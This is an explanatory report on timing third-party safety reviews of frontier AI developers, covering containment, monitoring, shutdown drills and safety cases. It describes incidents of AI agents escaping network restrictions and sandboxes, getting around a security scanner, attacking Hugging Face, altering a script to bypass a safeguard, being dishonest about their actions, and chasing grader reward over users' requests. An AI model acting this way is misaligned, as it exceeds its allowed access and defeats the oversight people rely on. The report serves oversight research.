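# When to hold third-party AI safety reviews: before training, before deployment, periodically or after incidents

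## What third-party reviews check and when they can be held

In a third-party review of an artificial intelligence (AI) company, people independent of the company examine its models, safeguards or conduct. The companies discussed here develop frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best of the day. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Reviewers work for government institutes that test models, for specialist evaluators such as the non-profit METR, and for accounting, security or law firms.

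Many reviews start from the company's safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Outsiders can read the framework but can't tell from it whether the company follows it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the company's own board and employees on other projects may not know either. The other usual reason for bringing in outsiders is that commercial pressure to release a model quickly makes the company a poor judge of whether the model is safe enough.

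The timing of a review matters because the company and its models keep changing. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most reviews were one-off and companies often updated their systems without letting outside assessors look again.

### Compliance, adequacy, evaluation and audit

Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "we test for biological risk before release".

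In a compliance review, an outsider finds out whether the company did that. She asks for the test records, compares their dates with the launch date, checks that staff tested the same version they released, and perhaps interviews the people who ran the tests. She does not judge the quality of the tests. Even so, the sentence is vague enough that she may struggle to decide whether a trial with fifty selected customers counts as release, or whether one afternoon of questions counts as testing. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking such commitments into controls, small checkable steps that the company either carried out or did not. For example, a named manager might have to sign off the biological results before launch. Without such controls, they warn, the reviewer can end up checking the company against wording that almost any conduct would satisfy. They give the example of OpenAI, which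 described its own risk thresholds as speculative and still open to refinement in its first framework, from 2023.

An adequacy review accepts the test records as accurate and assesses whether the tests, and the company's response to the results, are good enough to contain the risk. A quiz about pathogens, for example, may measure general microbiology and give little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, raises this concern. An adequacy reviewer might also object that testing "before release" is too late if employees use each model for months before the public does. A company can therefore pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides a limited adequacy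 review by scoring companies' published frameworks. Anyone can grade a published text against a list of criteria, but judging whether the safeguards work requires access to the company.

An evaluation tests the model itself. The evaluator might ask the model laboratory questions, with its safety training switched off, and score its answers against those of trained biologists. The result is a measurement that can be used as evidence in a compliance review (the company did run the test) or an adequacy review (the test was too easy), but it can't settle either review on its own.

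"Audit" is the most loosely used of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Their frontier AI audit combines all the work described above. Auditors with deep access to confidential material check the records of the biological tests, rerun some of the tests, and judge the company's practice against outside standards. Homewood and colleagues call their own proposal a "review" because audits tend to be more formal, to offer more assurance and often to concern legal duties.

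### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages, and reviewers have different evidence available at each stage. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) therefore proposes that an assessment rely only on information that exists at its stage, so that nobody expects a design reviewer to vouch for behaviour that appears only in use.

At the planning stage there is no model yet, so the reviewer checks documents that describe the intended uses, the sources of training data, the tests the company plans to run and the results that would make it stop. These plans are easy to change because the company only has to rewrite a document, which is why the Frontier Model Forum considers reviews of test methods most valuable early on. Data collection is also worth reviewing at this stage, since *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says evaluators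 and auditors commonly overlook how developers collect training data.

Pretraining is the long first run, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text and other material. At this stage, the reviewer can examine training logs and checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers save along the way, though a checkpoint may behave very differently from the finished product. The company can still filter data it has not yet used, tighten security, or stop. Starting again would be expensive, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

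Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant, strengthens its reasoning and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this stage and to extra computing power at the time of use, so a model that looked harmless at the end of pretraining may not remain so. Reviewers can test near-final versions with and without the refusals. If the fault lies in the refusals, another round of post-training will often fix it for much less than a new pretraining run would cost. If it lies in the pretraining data, fixing it is more expensive now than it would have been before pretraining.

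A company's own staff and automated systems often start using a model well before its public release. This internal use produces logs of real work, and the company can still withdraw access within hours without upsetting customers. But Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, for example if a thief copies it.

Just before public release, the reviewer can examine something very close to what users will get: the model, its filters, its standing instructions and the launch plan. The company can still postpone the release, restrict access or add safeguards. It keeps some of those options after launch if the model runs on its own servers, but loses them if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

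The company then updates the system, sometimes every few weeks. Users' actual habits, complaints, incidents and attempts at abuse provide evidence that no test could, and the company can usually reverse a bad update quickly once someone notices it. But updates also make earlier conclusions less reliable. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

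When the company retires the model and withdraws it from use, reviewers have the fullest record to examine but the fewest chances to correct problems. The company can still decide how long to keep the logs, how securely to store the weights, and what to do differently with the next model.

How early a review needs to happen depends on the fault it is meant to catch, because not every fault gets steadily harder to correct. A company can easily replace a bad filter at any time while it runs the model itself, but a bad choice of training data is easy to undo only before the training run.

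### Ad hoc, time-based and event-based reviews

Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, classify reviews by what determines when they happen. They devised this classification for compliance reviews, but it also works for adequacy reviews and evaluations.

A company commissions ad hoc reviews when it chooses. According to the paper, this may suit a company new to reviews, which can pick a time when its staff have room for the work. But gaps between reviews may grow long, and problems may go unnoticed in them. Outsiders also get little assurance, because they cannot count on there being another review. A company might also call in the reviewer only when its compliance looks good, though the paper cites no company that has done this. It could happen without bad faith. A manager might sensibly postpone a review until after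 a chaotic product launch, and the reviewer would then not see the company when it is most careless.

Time-based reviews take place at intervals that the company fixes in advance, such as every six or twelve months. They guarantee regular attention, and outsiders who know the schedule can trust that scrutiny will continue. Reviews held too rarely can't keep up with changes at a fast-moving company, while overly frequent ones tire staff and make the costs hard to justify. A known date also encourages what the authors call "review-time behavior", in which employees follow the rules for the weeks around the visit and then relax. Annual reviews are standard in many industries, and the authors favour them.

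Event-based reviews start when something on an agreed list happens, typically a planned release or a serious incident. This focuses scrutiny where the risk is highest, without frequent routine visits. It can also make use of the tendency of staff to behave better around a review, since they will be on their best behaviour in the weeks before a launch. The authors still expect companies to resist, because a review tied to a release can delay it. They note that a company with many models may face many triggers, and that long gaps between triggers give faults time to grow. Someone also has to decide what counts as a trigger. A new model clearly does, but a modest update may not, and Brundage and colleagues report no consensus yet on how large a change should reopen an earlier finding.

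The vocabulary for review timing is not settled. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which concerns a company's in-house auditors, uses "ad hoc" for unscheduled reviews that respond to an incident or a sudden change. Under the GovAI scheme, such a review would be event-based, provided the company had named the trigger beforehand. The paper also covers continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls, but this has no obvious place in the GovAI scheme.

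### What the choice of date trades off

Choosing when to hold a review means trading off how early reviewers find faults, how much they can know at that point, and what the review costs.

Detection delay is the time between when a fault starts and when a reviewer discovers it. If staff stop running the biological tests in March and a reviewer notices in December, the delay is nine months. The delay may do no harm if the company launches no models during that time, but if it launches four, all four reach the public without the tests the company promised.

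What a reviewer can learn depends partly on the date of the review, because some logs may not exist yet, and partly on access. Homewood and colleagues distinguish structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes; procedural evidence, such as internal reports and descriptions of how a process should run; operational evidence, from interviewing staff and watching them work; and technical evidence, from models, test results and system logs. Documents alone can support a useful but limited judgement. For example, METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level, and made recommendations without using the model's weights. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* states that a reviewer without operational evidence can judge only how a control is meant to work. *Expanding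 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) interprets the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as probably requiring companies to give evaluators broader access, covering checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's written reasoning.

Even a good reviewer with generous access before release will probably miss some faults that appear only afterward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A favorable review based on thin evidence is also dangerous because it gives people a false sense of security.

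Reviewers have to check more work to detect rarer faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives figures for spot checks on whether a company's staff still understand the research their AI systems help produce. If a share p of the work is faulty and the auditor draws n pieces at random, the chance of drawing at least one faulty piece is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If a twentieth is faulty, the same formula gives 90 audits, each of which takes someone an afternoon.

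Fees rise with the hours a reviewer spends. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a light engagement costs about $300,000 and the deepest costs several million dollars a year. Some expenses stay the same however small the review, which is harder on smaller companies. Staff time may be scarcer than money. Managers negotiate terms, lawyers oversee the documents, and engineers sit through interviews. These are often the safety engineers the company needs most in the weeks before a launch.

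The risk of exposing secrets is harder to estimate. A reviewer may learn where the company's security is weak, how it trains its models or when it plans to release them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers are only one kind of third party, so the count is evidence that outside access can lead to incidents, but it doesn't measure how often auditors cause them. Companies can reduce the risk by using monitored reading rooms and logging every file a reviewer opens, and a good reviewer may find security holes that the company had missed.

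How much a review delays a release also depends on what the company has agreed to do with the findings. Homewood and colleagues describe three policies: continue regardless of the findings, hold back certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas, or hold them back until it complies in all areas. Under the first policy, a review just before a release need not delay it, and the company may launch without fixing the faults found. Under the other two, the company can lose weeks of sales, so it has a strong reason to want the review earlier, when there is less to examine.

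## Reviews before and during training

Before a training run starts, there is no new model to test, but the reviewer can examine the computers the company will train it on, the company's forecasts of its capabilities, and the plans for handling problems. The reviewer can also test the training environment by having older models attack it.

### What a reviewer can examine before training

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the company's filters or monitoring. A thief can take them as soon as engineers save the first checkpoint, so they need protection from the first day of training. A reviewer can ask who is able to read the storage, whether one employee could copy the files out alone, and what happened the last time a team tried to steal them as an exercise. Late in 2026 Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next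 model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. To judge how safe the weights are, a reviewer would also need to know how many of those issues opened a path to them and how many similar ones remain.

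Containment means keeping a model inside its training environment. It matters most during reinforcement learning (RL), because the model may run code or use search tools. RL is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and automated graders reward good attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of containment: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these layers. A reviewer can ask for the same test before a training run, although the new model may be better at breaking through than the older models used in the test.

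The company should also forecast what the new model will be able to do. It can base the forecast on smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it held back its largest planned RL run and used smaller-scale training to study how the model behaved. The reviewer can ask for the forecast in writing, with a range, and compare the company's earlier forecasts with what happened. If the last three were too low, the company should plan for a stronger model than it expects.

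The reviewer next examines the planned tests and stopping conditions. They need to know which score would stop the run, who will read the result, and whether that person can stop the run without asking the manager whose project depends on it. Companies find it easier to agree on a stopping score before they have spent the money on training.

Safeguards also have to be ready in time. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical" capability. If a model is forecast to reach Critical in week 8 of a training run, and engineers need 12 weeks to finish isolating the cluster, the company should start the run four weeks later or plan to stop it in week 8.

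On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to environments that met its new security standard. A readiness review months earlier might have led OpenAI to start that work sooner, if the forecasts at the time had pointed to the danger. The reviewer should check the budget as well as the schedule, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that monitored models use when they run.

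### Checkpoint reviews

Reviewers who test a model during training must choose which checkpoints to test. Early safety frameworks based this choice on computing power. OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a run of the same size that uses it counts as twice as much effective compute.

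Suppose the last model a company tested used one unit of effective compute, and the next will use ten units at a steady rate over 100 days. Under the doubling rule, the company tests at two, four and eight units, on days 20, 40 and 80, and again at the end on day 100. Testing at every fourfold increase would leave only the tests on days 40 and 100. Even the doubling rule leaves a 40-day gap between tests, from day 40 to day 80. Adding a time-based rule, such as a test every 20 days, halves that gap.

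The safe spacing between tests depends on how suddenly abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every fourfold increase would catch a change like that partway through, but a change that took only a threefold increase could happen entirely between tests. For that reason, the essay favored OpenAI's rule over the wider spacing that Anthropic used at the time.

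Compute is a poorer guide now that more of the progress comes from post-training. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different basis for industry-wide capability limits, and wanted companies to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that the limits would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculated them on its own internal code. Before using perplexity as a trigger, a reviewer would have to measure it again on text she chose herself.

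Other test scores are a more direct trigger for a review. The company can run a short automated set of tests on every checkpoint and call the reviewer when a score passes an agreed value or has risen by more than an agreed amount since the last review. One useful score is how often the model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that does may behave better in tests than elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI has suggested thresholds on this measure that would block a training run from continuing.

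Testing several checkpoints can also reveal a trend that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI in which Apollo found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. If a reviewer can see when such a trend began, the company can go back to a checkpoint from before then and correct the graders.

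### Harm without a release

The main argument for reviewing this early is that some harms can happen before release, such as theft of the weights or trouble during internal use. A model can also reach outside systems during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. A training cluster can therefore contain a very capable model with fewer safeguards than the released version. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a review held just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

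The other argument is that stopping before training disrupts less work than stopping partway through. Anthropic's postponement set it back by at least six weeks, but it had no half-trained model to abandon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI interrupted work in progress when it paused RL training on models intended for deployment, a pause that lasted two weeks in August 2026, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards. As far as its announcement shows, Anthropic made its decision without an outside review, so the episode is evidence that a company can tolerate a delay before training, but it is less certain that a company would wait because a reviewer asked.

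### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent working on a search task in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to proceed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's admission that this safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

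The monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which left staff confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been mistaken for evidence that it had not reached an outside service.

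OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts the pause at 11 days, which matches a count from the day of the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

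There is less outside confirmation. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

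An outside review based on documents probably would not have caught the fault before the run. OpenAI had network restrictions and monitoring. In August it had also published a rule that if monitoring identified a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was of this kind, the run went on for about two hours too long, but a reviewer reading the rule beforehand could not have known that staff would fail to follow it. Testing a checkpoint's capabilities would not have exposed the gap either, and a reviewer checking the grading would have found the penalty in place.

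Practical tests of the environment had a better chance of finding these faults. A team trying to break out might have found the gap, just as OpenAI's agents found others during the pause. The reviewer could also have set off a harmless alert without warning and timed the shutdown, which would probably have exposed the faulty automatic stop. OpenAI has since built a central control that it says can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the September delay seems to have come before anyone gave the order, so a drill should time the whole sequence from the first alert.

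### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for future runs, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training it. OpenAI states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, but it treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. The guidelines cover only RL, so a developer could start a pretraining run without the documentation or a safety case.

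The documentation would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The training team would review its data and graders for tasks that reward cheating, and store transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. It would also test its sandboxes by having checkpoints from frontier runs attack them, once a safety analysis had cleared the checkpoints for this use. Using these checkpoints partly solves the problem that older models may be weaker attackers than the new one.

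*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest press account of OpenAI's approval process. Once the team has written its safety case, another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

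Under the guidelines, OpenAI's managers would decide whether a training run went ahead. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, would have access to the documents, and auditors would get enough access to verify the claims in them. The guidelines do not specify whether the auditors would come from outside the company. The blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not confined to one level of management. thezvi also argues that an attempt to get around a restriction should count as an incident even if the controls block it. The misread alerts in September support this, because some successful escapes looked like failures when attempts were judged by whether the agent achieved its goal.

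The automatic pause in the guidelines also has a weakness. As 卜 describes it, a run stops if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. In September somebody acknowledged the alert within minutes, and the run continued. The 30-minute rule from August is stronger because activity has to stop unless staff can show the alert is false. A reviewer should ask which of the two rules the software enforces and which depends on staff remembering it.

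Outsiders gained a role in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will sample checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest RL run to date. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will see safety-case documents when it assesses OpenAI's alignment tests. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. They include evaluations and some adequacy review, but no compliance review of the approval process.

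### Why an early review may find little

Before training, reviewers can only forecast what the model itself will be like, and such forecasts have a poor record. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also assumed that a model that passed would still be below the danger level at six times the compute, so training could safely continue during the next tests. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests could not establish this buffer. They measured the existing model, and there was no reliable way to predict from its scores how a model with six times the compute would perform.

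The October 2024 version of the policy replaced the buffer with informal staff forecasts of whether results would rise before the next full round of tests. It kept the fourfold trigger and added a second for six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Mathur reports that by November 2026 the company was also assessing the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training.

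Behaviour may be even harder to forecast than capability. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without permission. The older model's behaviour gave little reason to expect this. The company hopes to reuse the same base model in further RL runs, so it probably won't need a new pretraining run to fix the problem.

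Plans can also change after the reviewer leaves. A researcher may add a search tool or a new grader in the second week of a run, and the containment test done before the run then no longer covers what the model can reach. To guard against this, the reviewer can list the facts her conclusion depends on and state that it lapses if any of them changes. This is useful only if someone at the company is responsible for telling her about such changes.

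Secrecy is the hardest objection to overcome, because companies guard their training methods closely. METR argued in October 2026 that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this with the November agreements, under which OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research to protect its intellectual property and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly which questions it could not assess, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

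The first two objections concern predictions about the new model, so they apply much less to security reviews. The weight storage, network barriers and shutdown procedure all exist before the training run, and a reviewer can test them without knowing how the model will turn out. An early review should spend most of its time on these safeguards and treat the forecast mainly as a reason to prepare for a range of outcomes. Secrecy still makes containment harder to test, but a reviewer needs to know far less about the training method to test whether a model can get out of a sandbox than to judge what the training will produce.

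### Duties in company frameworks and law

Company frameworks have included tests during training from the start. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies, found that they typically planned evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. The companies mostly assigned these decisions to themselves. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Google DeepMind's internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

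OpenAI's duty to have safeguards during development applies only at the Critical level. The company also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting Californian and European rules. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal deployments where a model might circumvent oversight. Neither group includes models still in training.

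California and the European Union both regulate some of what developers do before a model is released, but neither makes a company wait for an outsider's approval before it starts training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute, which can be before the training run ends. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also commit to lighter tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of compute or time.

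These duties may grow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how other states and countries govern AI. Amodei has called for a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Until such a law exists, a reviewer can delay a training run only if the company has agreed beforehand to allow it.

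### A procedure for the reviewer

The company and the reviewer should agree in advance which findings will delay a training run or stop one in progress. A reasonable rule is to delay or stop the run when a fault could cause harm before the next review and staff can't fix it safely while training continues. This rule would cover a security gap that exposes the model's weights, but usually not a weak test of the model's biology knowledge, because the company can improve that test before anyone relies on the result.

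| What to request | What should hold up the run | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the people and systems that can read the weights, and the results of the latest theft exercise | The exercise succeeded and the route is still open | After any change to storage or access |
| A map of the training network, and permission to attack it with the strongest existing models | A tester gets out, or the network has changed since the last attack test | With checkpoints from the run, and after the company adds a tool or service |
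| The alert log, the shutdown rule and an unannounced drill | The automatic stop fails, or staff exceed the company's own time limit | After every serious alert, and at random during the run |
| A written capability forecast with a range, alongside earlier forecasts and their outcomes | The high end of the range calls for safeguards that will not be ready in time | At every checkpoint review |
| Planned tests, stopping scores and the names of those who can stop the run | No score would stop the run, or only the project's own manager can stop it | When effective compute doubles, after an agreed number of days, or when a score jumps |
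| The safety case, the dissent report and the team's reply | The case depends on an assumption that nobody has tested, or the team has left a serious objection unanswered | As soon as an assumption proves false |

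## Reviews before internal use and before public release

Outside testers have mostly timed their work to a model's public release. By then, the company's own staff may have relied on the model for months, which is a reason to hold a separate review before internal use.

### The case for reviewing internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why a review tied to release can come too late, since a model can cause harm before then, including during internal use. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR thinks a powerful AI model has less in common with a car, which is crash-tested before sale because the main danger is to the customer, than with a dangerous pathogen, which researchers have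 to keep secure long before anyone uses it.

A company can stop customers from misusing a model by closing public access, and stop staff by withdrawing their access, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. Security therefore needs checking before training, and a review before internal use can concentrate on what employees might do with the model and how the model itself behaves. At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before *widespread* internal use, and it still considers tests before release probably necessary.

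But reviewing every internal model could be slow and expensive. If a company gave its staff 20 model versions a year and paid for the lightest kind of review, which Brundage and colleagues estimate costs about $300,000, the reviews would cost $6 million a year. If each took two weeks and they ran one after another, they would take 40 weeks, and employees would often be waiting for a model that was already out of date. There may also be too few evaluators. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how fast development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on them.

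The industry has another reason to prefer later tests. The Frontier Model Forum considers tests that outsiders run with their own methods most valuable on a representative model that is close to deployment or already deployed. Findings on an earlier version may reflect development quirks that will be gone by launch. This is a good argument if the purpose is to protect customers, but employees use the development version, and its quirks can do damage before they disappear.

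The cost objection is harder to answer, but it applies to reviewing every version. A company could approve minor versions based on its own tests and bring in outside reviewers when it wants to give a model to many more people, let it run unattended for much longer, or connect it to more sensitive systems.

### A model that OpenAI had to withdraw from its staff

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 20 July, the company disclosed that it had paused internal access to another unreleased model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group had been using it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

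In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, at a point where earlier models had given up, and then posted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked idea was a harmless improvement in training, but OpenAI couldn't make it private again.

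In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

After pausing access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

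The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards will catch new kinds of failure, since OpenAI designed them around failures like those in the replay. OpenAI also notes that the model does not necessarily repeat a bad action when it gets the same task again. An outside reviewer could have tried tasks that the designers hadn't seen.

It is less clear that an outside reviewer would have caught the original problem before internal use began. A reviewer using tests like OpenAI's would probably have passed the model too. But she could have asked whether the tests lasted as long as the model's real tasks would, since a 20-minute test cannot show what a model does after an hour of failed attempts.

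OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that companies should start with limited, monitored use. Serious misbehaviour can be rare enough that a short test would probably miss it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI ran it through a simulation of its employees' coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, the model altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system. At a rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks, a reviewer who ran 500 tasks would have only a 27% chance of seeing such a case, and would need to run about 4,800 for a 95% chance.

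Few outside reviewers can run that many realistic tasks in a week, but a few hundred employees can produce them through their normal work. This suggests splitting the internal review in two. The first part is a short check of capabilities and containment before anyone uses the model. In the second, a small group uses the model with full logging, and the outside reviewer reads a sample of the logs and everything the monitor flagged before the company opens access to everyone else.

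OpenAI followed a similar sequence for Astra without an outside reviewer, setting and grading its own tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then went through a period of restricted access before becoming broadly available to staff as a coding agent. Outside reviewers could take part in both steps, and METR has begun to measure the dangers of models that companies use only in secret, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes.

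### A test before release, step by step

An outside test starts with an agreement about what the tester may see, do and publish. Many of these are voluntary, including those OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

Publication terms need particular care. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information, and its communications and legal teams required the right to review and approve the public report. METR noted that no other report on its website had this condition. This may have let METR learn more, but readers had to trust that OpenAI's staff had removed nothing important. A narrower clause would let the company remove only trade secrets and security details, give it ten working days to do so, and allow the tester to state that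 something is missing.

The company then supplies the tester with a version of the model. An early checkpoint gives her more time but is less like the model the public will use, so she can build and debug her tests on it and save the last few days for rerunning the most important ones on the version planned for release. To repeat the company's own tests, she may need a version nearly identical to the one the company tested, along with the original prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. She should record a digital fingerprint of the model's files so that someone can later check whether the company released the version she tested.

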